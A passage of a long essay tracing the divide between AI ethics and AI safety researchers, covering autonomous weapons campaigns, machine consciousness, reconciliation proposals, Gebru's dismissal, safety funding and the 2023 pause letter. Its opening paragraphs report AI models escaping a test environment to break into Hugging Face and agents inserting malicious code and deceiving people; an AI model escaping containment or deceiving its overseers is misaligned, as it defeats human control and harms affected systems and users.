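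This became a practical matter in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Asked in September about incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

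The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also pointed to agents that had inserted malicious code and deceived people.

These incidents show that the expert group was mistaken to treat the whole subject as distant, though none of them is a takeover and they don't prove that Bostrom was right. How much harm the mistake did is harder to judge. The guidelines were voluntary, and the EU had legal powers over models by the time it needed them. At most, it lost a few years in which officials could have learned about the problem and paid for research on it.

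### Killer robots in Geneva

The early agendas did address autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in 2013. In May 2014, experts presented their views at the United Nations in Geneva, where delegates from 87 countries spoke, according to political scientist Charli Carpenter's article *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon.

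The AI Act does not cover military AI. The Commission excluded it from the start because EU countries keep control over national security, a reason unrelated to science fiction. Many of the countries that accepted binding rules for hiring software have also called for rules on autonomous weapons, but they have to negotiate those with Russia and the United States.

There is disagreement over whether the name "killer robots" has helped or hurt those negotiations. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) argue in *When stigmatization does not work* that it hurt them. They point out that campaigners won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in less than a decade each, while the campaign against killer robots, with almost two hundred member organisations, had nothing comparable after ten years.

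As the coalition against killer robots grew, its supporters contradicted one another about what they opposed. Some said that killer robots did not yet exist, while others said they were already here. They also disagreed about whether such weapons must use AI. If not, the term would cover much older weapons that follow a fixed script. Russia argued in 2017 that there were no working examples to discuss, and in 2018 China could say that there was no agreed definition.

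The other reason is the imagery. Campaigners tried to keep the Terminator out of the debate. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said in 2013 that killer robots were not "self-willed", and Stuart Russell says he asked journalists to stop using the Terminator's picture and "failed miserably". Newspapers kept printing it, which gave opponents an easy reply. Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, wrote in 2020 that activists had built their message around Skynet because it provoked an emotional reaction. He asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots of that kind, and added that the world was hardly on a slippery slope towards them. He developed the complaint in New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*.

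In this case an official did use the contrast with fiction against a present-day concern.

Both sides could draw on fiction, though. In the second *Terminator* film, a reprogrammed robot protects a boy and obeys his orders. Between 2014 and 2022, American submissions to the UN talks similarly described autonomous weapons as machines that would shield people from harm, carry out a commander's wishes and strike more accurately than humans. A 2018 submission that Solovyeva and Hynek quote compares the weapons' potential to save lives with that of medical AI and safer cars.

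Carpenter and Kevin Young, another political scientist, tested how much the label "killer robots" affects public opinion. They report in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the phrase for only some of them. Half the participants first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Neither the phrase nor the questions made a significant difference. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but they were a small group. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on the campaign's name.

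Ford was probably wrong to suggest that Skynet explained the opposition to these weapons. When survey participants gave their own reasons, most were moral or tactical, and few mentioned science fiction. But a survey of the public can't show whether the name weakened the campaign with governments, which is the more important part of Solovyeva and Hynek's claim.

Their comparison with other treaties also has a weakness. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN weapons convention, where a single state can block a decision. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have worked mostly within the convention. They also face governments that expect these weapons to be decisive, whereas few generals expected that of blinding lasers.

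The outcome in November 2026 fits this explanation. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented the convention's members from starting treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Neither position depended on science fiction scenarios like Skynet. Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

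The label "killer robot" may have done more damage to the agenda by narrowing it. It describes a weapon that acts alone, but many military systems now in use suggest targets and leave a person to approve them, so they fall outside the campaign's definition. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each person a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli army disputed this account. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues more broadly that rules for conventional autonomous weapons were not written for modern AI, including systems whose decisions are hard to interpret, and invites AI researchers to take a greater part in the policy debate.

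### Consciousness and moral status

Apart from the EU expert group's draft, hardly any official document of the period discussed whether AI systems might one day be conscious and deserve protection, although philosophers were discussing the question. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended the possibility of rights for AI in 2015, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a passage on "mind crime", the harm a machine might do by creating and destroying conscious simulations inside itself. The Asilomar principles address superintelligence but do not mention the welfare of machines, so fear of science fiction cannot be the main explanation for the omission.

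Science fiction did come up in a related dispute in 2018, when experts who objected to "electronic persons" complained that it had distorted the idea. But they were arguing about who should pay for accidents, not whether robots could feel. Legal status doesn't depend on feeling. A robot could have it without feeling anything, as companies do, and an animal can feel pain without being able to sign a contract. The two subjects are easy to confuse, though, and after the proposal for legal status collapsed, politicians had little reason to raise the question of whether robots could feel.

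The best reason for leaving out machine consciousness was that nobody knew how to test for it. Scientists disagree about what makes a human brain conscious, so they can't just look for the same thing in a machine. A language model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence, because it was trained on text in which people describe theirs. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, based largely on his conversations with it. Google rejected the claim.

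Birhane and van Dijk also raised a moral objection when they argued in 2020 against debating robot rights. They thought that machines were tools people used on other people, and that concern for the tool could hide the person it harmed. This worry is serious when a company might benefit from blaming its product. In 2021, Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because copies of a suffering machine could multiply the suffering enormously. The objection has less force against his proposal, since the ban would have restricted developers.

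Researchers have since found a way to study AI consciousness without first settling whether it is possible. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed the features that are important in several scientific theories of consciousness, then looked for them in AI systems. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. Their conclusions depend on the theories and on the assumption that a computer could be conscious at all. But if anyone had asked, researchers could have attempted something similar in 2018, when the EU's experts were arguing over the subject.

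### Between the next product and superintelligence

In 2019 Edward Parson and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that scholars mostly discussed the near future of AI while popular accounts focused on threats to human survival. They thought AI could transform society long before it reached human-level intelligence. It might change who holds power, how courts and governments reach decisions, and what work is worth, without having a will of its own.

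Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the neglected period the "medium term" in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). He hypothesized that medium-term AI matters both to people who care mainly about present systems and to people who care mainly about superintelligence. He tested this hypothesis on government institutions, cooperation between competitors, companies and the military. For instance, if companies learn to cooperate on safety standards in the 2020s, they may be better at it when much more dangerous systems arrive. He found some support for the hypothesis but thought the matter was unclear in several areas.

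Some researchers had looked at this period. Hawking and his co-authors named economic upheaval as a medium-term danger in 2014. In February 2018, researchers from Bostrom's institute, its Cambridge counterpart, OpenAI and several other organisations published a report on the malicious use of AI over roughly the next five years. They expected cheaper cyberattacks, convincing fake videos and automated persuasion. Their forecast matched much of what followed, and it came largely from people whom critics accused of caring only about the distant future.

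No one seems to have explicitly cited science fiction as a reason to leave out the medium term. But the medium term is probably where contrasting present harms with science fiction most clearly affected how people thought. A writer who contrasts biased software with the Terminator gives readers two choices, and they overlook whatever lies between. In 2017, for example, mass persuasion by language models was neither a documented harm nor the plot of a famous film. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also left out the middle. The medium term would also have been the hardest part of any agenda to fill, because it is difficult to write rules for technology that does not exist yet and whose form nobody can predict.

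### A diversion within AI ethics

Some critics thought the work on bias was itself a distraction. In December 2018, Powles (2018) and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that academics and companies had seized on fairness because they could turn it into mathematics. Nissenbaum had been writing about biased computer systems since the 1990s, so the criticism came from within the field.

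Powles and Nissenbaum objected that bias is a social problem and that treating it as a computing problem hides its causes. A company can adjust a hiring program until it recommends equal numbers of men and women without changing who can afford the training or who looks after the children. They also thought that correcting a system's bias could make things worse. If facial recognition works badly on women of colour because the training data include too few of them, the obvious fix is to collect more images of their faces. The police can then identify them more reliably, which those women may not want. Powles and Nissenbaum thought people should ask, "Should we be building these systems at all?" They wanted citizens to be able to hold companies to account from outside and to stop the use of a system that did society too much harm.

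Powles and Nissenbaum's essay has the same structure as the argument that superintelligence is a distraction, and the same gap. They would need to show that work on bias took attention that would otherwise have gone to banning systems. Ochigame described how Microsoft lobbied for bias testing in Washington state when cities elsewhere were banning facial recognition, so a technical fix could serve as an alternative to a ban. But Buolamwini and Gebru's error measurements also gave the campaigners for those bans some of their best evidence.

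Others wanted to keep the subject of bias but broaden it. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) pointed out that sociologists had long studied how societies reproduce inequality and had more precise terms for it than "bias". A program that predicts the future from the past will tend to preserve the existing order even when its data are accurate. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) warned that systems trained on data reflecting injustice could set back decades of progress on equal rights.

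Early AI ethics guidelines gave little attention to the labour and energy that AI systems require. Most writers on AI and work discussed the jobs that machines might take, and far fewer discussed the people whose work makes the machines function. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, described workers who label images and check content for small payments, often without knowing who employs them. In the same year, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one method of developing a language model, which required an unusually large amount of computation, could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. That was an extreme case, but few people had made the calculation before. Sustainability appeared in only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed, and Hagendorff noticed that guidelines hardly ever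 mentioned less visible burdens such as poorly paid labelling work or energy use.

Concentrated power received more attention from scholars than from the bodies that wrote principles. Calo warned about it in 2017, and AI Now made it a theme of its reports. The issue has become harder to ignore because few companies can afford to train the largest models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* counts the centralisation of power among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

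None of these omitted subjects, such as electricity use, sounds like science fiction, yet the guidelines neglected them about as thoroughly as they neglected superintelligence. Hagendorff's observation that guidelines favour problems engineers can solve explains this better than a fear of being associated with science fiction. So does Ochigame's account of company influence, since paying labellers properly or deciding not to build a product costs money. The same pressures could have kept other subjects off the agenda too, regardless of what people thought of science fiction.

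### In defence of the films

Most of the neglected subjects had already appeared in well-known stories, so people who dismissed science fiction because of its robots also dismissed a fairly good list of questions. Karel Čapek's robot play of 1920 is about a company that manufactures cheap workers. *Blade Runner* (1982) is about how anyone could tell whether an artificial being deserves to be treated as a person. Skynet begins as a military system that a government has put in control of its weapons.

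In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal tried to map these questions systematically. They examined some 300 works, mostly from the English-speaking West, and found four hopes that each turn into a fear. People hope machines will help them live longer, but fear they will stop being human in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear being useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear people will no longer need one another. And they hope for power over others, but fear the machines will rise against them. Only the last of these fears is the plot of *The Terminator*. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal based the eight statements they put to the British public on this scheme.

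*Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, an essay prompted by the 3D rerelease of the second *Terminator* film, cites Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which people raise clones to supply organs. The story lets readers consider what they would owe to someone whom a technology had made useful, even if they don't believe anyone is planning this. They can do so before there is a real case or anyone has money at stake.

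The political scientist Isabella Hermann is more cautious. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors* (2021), she argued that robots in films are mostly there for dramatic reasons and often stand for something human, such as slavery, exclusion or the wish to be loved. Audiences that take these films as forecasts will misunderstand both the films and the technology. Films need characters, so they give machines faces, feelings and enemies. A film about a hospital that buys a diagnostic program without asking for the test results would be unlikely to succeed.

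Hermann's argument also counts against people who cite films to dismiss a risk. If *The Terminator* was never a forecast, its lack of realism is not evidence about what an AI system might do. A regulator could still learn something from *2001: A Space Odyssey* by asking why the crew could check HAL's work only against another computer of the same model on Earth, which gave a different answer.

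## Attempts at reconciliation and a widening split, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2021, several scholars tried to persuade people worried about biased software and people worried about superintelligence that they could work together. Four proposals explained how, and each had at least one author at an institute that studied catastrophic or existential risk. The safety community probably had more to gain from an agreement then, since most lists of AI principles already included fairness and very few discussed loss of control.

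### Baum's new dividing line

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute answered Crawford's New York Times essay within four months. In a column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) argued that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems, because some actions help with both. An army may want a drone that kills terrorists without killing civilians, and the designers of a superintelligent stock trader would want it to make money without physically attacking anyone. In both cases, engineers would have to stop a machine from doing damage while it pursues another goal, which they did not yet know how to do.

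Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to explain why they disagreed. Some futurists want to build general AI because it is a long-held dream in their field. Others believe that future lives count as much as present ones, and conclude that whatever could change the course of history matters most. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to neglect racial bias, because they expect it to matter little in the long run.

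Presentists, in his account, are mostly researchers who prefer systems they can build and test. He cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2010, six years before Crawford's essay, that colleagues avoided work on advanced AI for fear of "losing our respectability".

Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it because it is interesting. Worried presentists and worried futurists are both societalists, so they could work together to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, support technical work on safety, and bring people who understand AI into government. Baum also rewrote Crawford's passage about distraction, replacing the worry about superintelligence with "intellectual triumphalism".

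He had therefore kept the distraction argument but given it a new target, which was not a good choice. Many people build AI for money, which makes them neither intellectualists nor societalists. Hardly any laboratory admits to building AI for its own sake, so nearly everyone could call themselves a societalist and continue to disagree.

Baum also admitted that it would often be better to emphasise near-term issues, because AI researchers and officials found them more interesting. He expected that some people drawn in by those issues would later start to care about the distant future. A presentist could fairly read this as a plan to recruit people to long-term concerns.

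### Concrete problems and real accidents

Baum's example of research that both sides could support was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper whose cleaning robot the White House had borrowed. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, both then at the AI Now Institute, tested how well that paper described real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), they took three of the original paper's problems and found a real case for each. They seem to have written this workshop paper around 2020 but did not post it publicly until 2024.

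"Safe exploration" means letting a system learn by trial and error without causing harm. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human supervisor was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed an inadequate safety culture, finding that Uber's managers could check on their drivers' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so". An engineer might instead conclude that the company had failed to plan for an absent supervisor.

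In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it and did not do so. Safety researchers call the ability to override a system "safe interruptibility", and it was the idea behind Google's "red button".

As their example of "negative side effects", Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private viewing records. The company benefited from the same data that put its customers at risk. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong protection American law gave video records. They added harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as underpaid labelling work and the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition.

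"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a system based on IBM's Watson to advise cancer doctors. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe describe how a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer in 2018 based on a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. They present this as part of the reason the programme closed, but the hospital had broken with IBM by 2017, so the example illustrates the system's weakness but cannot help explain the closure.

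The car cases are the most convincing. In both, a safety mechanism existed but the people around it did not use it. Studying the software would not have revealed this. Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research focused too much on the developer's control of a system and too little on companies, users and the people a system affects. They did not compare the field to science fiction in their criticism.

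The case-study method has limits. *Concrete Problems* had defined an accident as a harmful and unexpected result, but Netflix could have foreseen the risk to its subscribers. Case studies also cover only failures that have already happened, whereas safety researchers worry about some that nobody could study afterwards. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report.

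### Links between the two, and four questions in place of two labels

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), proposed something like an exchange. People concerned with the long term should pay attention to current policies and partnerships, because these could shape what happens when AI is much more capable. People concerned with the short term could draw on the others' experience in forecasting and contingency planning. The exchange is uneven, because it gives a safety researcher a strong reason to care about the rules for hospital software, but a researcher trying to document discrimination in that software may have little use for a forecast.

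The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a better case for looking ahead. People recognised algorithmic bias as a serious problem only after scandals such as the one over parole scores, and waiting for a scandal does more harm as the systems become more important. Research on human-level AI, by contrast, is too abstract to guide many decisions today. The essay connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict early on what a technology will do, and by the time they can, it is often too late to change it. It recommends studying the next five to 15 years.

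Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the two labels were themselves part of the trouble. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things, sometimes switching between them within one definition. Each is a matter of degree. Facial recognition, which the old labels simply make a near-term issue, can illustrate all four:

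| Dimension | What a researcher chooses between | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | existing AI and much more advanced AI | Existing: police forces already use it |
| Impacts | immediate effects and effects far in the future | Both: a wrongful arrest now, or a lasting change in what people expect to keep private |
| Certainty | well-understood problems and speculative ones | Researchers have measured the error rates, but nobody knows how constant surveillance would change political protest |
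| Extremity | problems of any size and only the very largest | Anything from one mistaken arrest to a state that can follow everybody |

Two people who study the same cameras may therefore be working on different problems. Someone who fears that a government could use the cameras to make itself impossible to remove from power has a good deal in common with a safety researcher, even though the technology already exists. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work in this area, the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they thought others had neglected. They classified AI Now as focused on present systems and immediate effects.

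They used their scheme to explain the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as a disagreement about whether work on the problem of superintelligence was important and feasible now, though the two had seemed to be arguing about when superintelligence would arrive.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper with approval and called the divide artificial, though "sore and contentious". But clearer descriptions do not remove differences in people's priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves saw a tension between working on problems that are certain and working on problems that may be extreme, and suspected it was a main cause of the division. Their four dimensions also leave out who owns a system and who has to live with its effects, which had mattered most in Raji and Dobbe's cases.

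### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed using "incompletely theorized agreements" in AI policy. In law, the term describes cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Constitutional scholars use it to explain how courts and legislatures manage to act, and how countries with incompatible philosophies could adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas argued that such agreements suit urgent issues where the underlying dispute cannot be settled soon.

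Stix and Maas gave the publication of AI research as one example. Some people worried that criminals and propagandists would misuse new language models, while others worried about what might follow from openly developing far more advanced systems. Both groups could ask researchers to consider possible misuse before releasing their work. Stix and Maas thought the same approach would work for military AI, disinformation, and tools that companies or governments use to steer people's behaviour.

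In "Bridging the Gap" (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas drew on history to argue that divided experts lose influence. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA and discussed the risks openly, which helped inform policymakers. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the missile treaty also suited both superpowers.

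Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or its wording may be so vague that everyone can sign it, such as a call for developers to "ensure responsible AI development". Stix was then coordinating the EU's expert group, which had spent months looking for wording that all 52 members could accept.

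This was the most practical of the four proposals, and the later campaign to bring general-purpose AI under the AI Act worked in much this way. The proposal requires each side to believe that the other's involvement does no harm, which was becoming harder when the paper appeared in January 2021.

### Gebru's dismissal

Timnit Gebru, who had measured the errors of facial analysis software with Joy Buolamwini, co-led Google's ethical AI team. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. The dispute was about a draft paper on the risks of large language models, which she had written with Emily Bender, colleagues at Google and others.

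Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both sides' emails. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that the reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met conditions that included naming everyone consulted in the review, and that the company accepted her resignation.

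Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Managers then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. A manager could only read her the objections from a confidential document, without saying who had made them. Most of her email was about how Google treated women and black employees.

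MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives reasons to doubt Dean's version. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on efficiency and bias. Gebru had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. Google also had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine relied on BERT, a language model.

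The conflict in these emails was between a critic and her employer, and neither Gebru nor Dean mentioned superintelligence or safety researchers. It supported what Ochigame had written a year earlier about company influence on AI ethics. Bender feared a "chilling effect" because many leading ethics researchers worked for large technology companies.

The paper came out in March 2021 at FAccT, the fairness conference. Its printed author list includes "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Gebru's team and whom Google had dismissed in February. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credited Mitchell by her real name, along with three colleagues missing from the printed list.

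Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, began with the size of the models. BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, when Google published it. By early 2021 the company had built a model with 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues made four main objections:

- Training such models uses a great deal of energy. The people most exposed to climate change, such as those living in the Maldives, are among the least likely to benefit, because companies do not build comparable models for their languages.
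- Text from the internet overrepresents the young, people in rich countries and those who hold dominant views. The collections are too large for anyone to document, so people harmed by what is in them have little hope of finding the cause.
- The models take research effort away from approaches that might achieve real understanding of language.
- Readers see meaning in fluent text even when there is none, which makes the models useful for deception.

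The objection about research effort has the same form as the distraction argument, except that the distraction is a profitable product rather than a film plot. Later developments have weakened it more than the other objections. Bender and colleagues held that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. Either there are far more such tasks than most readers would have guessed in 2021, or the models do something else as well. The objections about energy, data and deception do not depend on which is true.

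### Two claims on the same machines

Until about 2020 the two communities could ignore each other because they mostly studied different things. That changed when both began to study language models. When a model produced racist abuse, an ethics researcher would ask where the text had come from and who had decided to release the product. A safety researcher would see a general-purpose system that did not do what its makers wanted, and wonder what a more capable one might do. Stix and Maas had already asked whether such failures were small-scale evidence of the difficulties to come or if that was reading too much into them.

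In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published in August 2022, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that teams in universities and the major laboratories were working on ethics, by which she meant mainly privacy and bias. Other teams, at fewer laboratories, worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want as they grow more powerful. Piper observed that the two groups were now often "working on similar problems", but the headline called them "deeply divided".

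Piper wrote for a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and her description of alignment, which ends with people handing humanity's future to systems they do not understand, suggests that she took the danger seriously. Her evidence is still useful, because a writer on the safety side had no obvious reason to exaggerate the division. It also counts against the explanation that the communities were apart only because they studied different machines, since working on the same ones should then have brought them together.

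### The money

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the most important things anyone could do. Open Philanthropy, the main donor to AI safety, had close ties to the movement, and so did the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

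Gebru attacked this funding in November 2022, the month Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed. Her Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), points out that the movement's career service ranked AI safety research and AI governance as its top two recommendations, and that its donors paid for student groups and courses at leading universities. A safety workshop at a major machine-learning conference was advertising $100,000 of FTX money in best-paper prizes, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

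The largest figure in the essay is the $704 million raised by Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021 as an AI safety company. Gebru wrote that most of the money came from donors linked to effective altruism and that Anthropic had raised it the previous year, although $580 million arrived in 2022. The total was more than 25 times the size of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the largest fund for AI ethics in the previous decade. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic's investors expected a return and the company used the money to build language models as well as to study their safety.

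Gebru argued that people who feared a future catastrophe were causing harm in the present in the name of preventing it. In her account, they had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 "set off a race" to build ever larger models, which spread hateful text and disinformation.

She was right that much of the money for safety went to companies that built the models. Her claim about who started the race is weaker, because the list of models in her own paper with Bender shows rapid growth before GPT-3. Nvidia had a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion in early 2020. Neither company was acting on a fear of superintelligence. Google wasn't either; it wanted better search results. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Microsoft's model and surely sped up the race, but the race had already begun.

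The movement also paid for research that shaped the debate. AI Impacts, whose 2022 survey asked machine-learning researchers about the risk of human extinction, had received support from four organisations linked to effective altruism, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. That support does not show that the researchers' answers were wrong, but people who already distrusted the donors would be unlikely to accept its survey as neutral evidence. By then, each side was judging the other's work partly by who had paid for it.

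### What the contrast contributed

The contrast with fiction helped create the impression of two camps. Baum treated Crawford's essay as representative of one of them, and Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Crawford and Calo's *Nature* article as an example of the hostility. The papers that proposed reconciliation may have made matters slightly worse, since each had to describe a division before proposing to heal it. Stix and Maas warned that a merely perceived division can become self-fulfilling.

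The dismissal of science fiction scenarios explains much less of what happened after 2020. Google would have had the same commercial reasons to object to Gebru's paper if nobody had ever brought up science fiction. Donors funded AI safety because they believed the argument about superintelligence, and the sceptical essays had evidently not dissuaded them.

Gebru's essay kept some of the old language, ending with a rejection of a "hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few". Crawford had written in similar terms in 2016 about affluent white men who feared AI as an apex predator. But Crawford complained that such people were overlooking damage done by others, while Gebru accused them of doing the damage themselves. She based this accusation on where the money went rather than on whether their fears resembled a film.

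*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes the split to the safety community treating the problem as one of control and the ethics community treating it as one of justice. This explanation does not depend on science fiction, and it fits the dispute over facial recognition well. A program that recognises every face correctly and follows police instructions exactly is under control, but many of the people who campaigned to ban facial recognition would have objected to it even more than to an inaccurate one.

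## The public quarrel of 2023 and tests of the distraction argument

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, an open letter turned a disagreement among researchers into international news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Montreal research institute Mila, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually carried more than 31,000 names, though some of the early ones were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute began to verify signatures after false ones appeared for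 Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The signatories asked whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. AI ethics researchers had been asking for several of these measures for years. But the letter does not mention bias or discrimination, and neither do the institute's lists of 2015 and 2017. The institute had nonetheless cited GPT-3's bias against Muslims when it lobbied the European Union in 2021.

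### Cited against their will

The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues. The signatories cited it as evidence that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender and her colleagues had warned that fluent text makes deception easier, so the citation fits the letter's worry about propaganda, but not its worry about nonhuman minds, because they had also denied that language models understand anything.

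Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Musk's foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest donor on the institute's list. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cites, had written with Benjamin Bucknall about how existing AI might contribute to an existential catastrophe. She complained that less dramatic risks did not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

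*Stochastic Parrots* lists four authors, who published a joint reply to the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarks, but thought fearmongering about powerful digital minds overshadowed them. They wanted rules for what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time.

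Stix and Maas had hoped in 2021 that people could support the same measures for different reasons. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, shared several of the letter's demands but still attacked it, because it gave more space to its reasons than to its demands and they thought those reasons did harm.

### The experts sign

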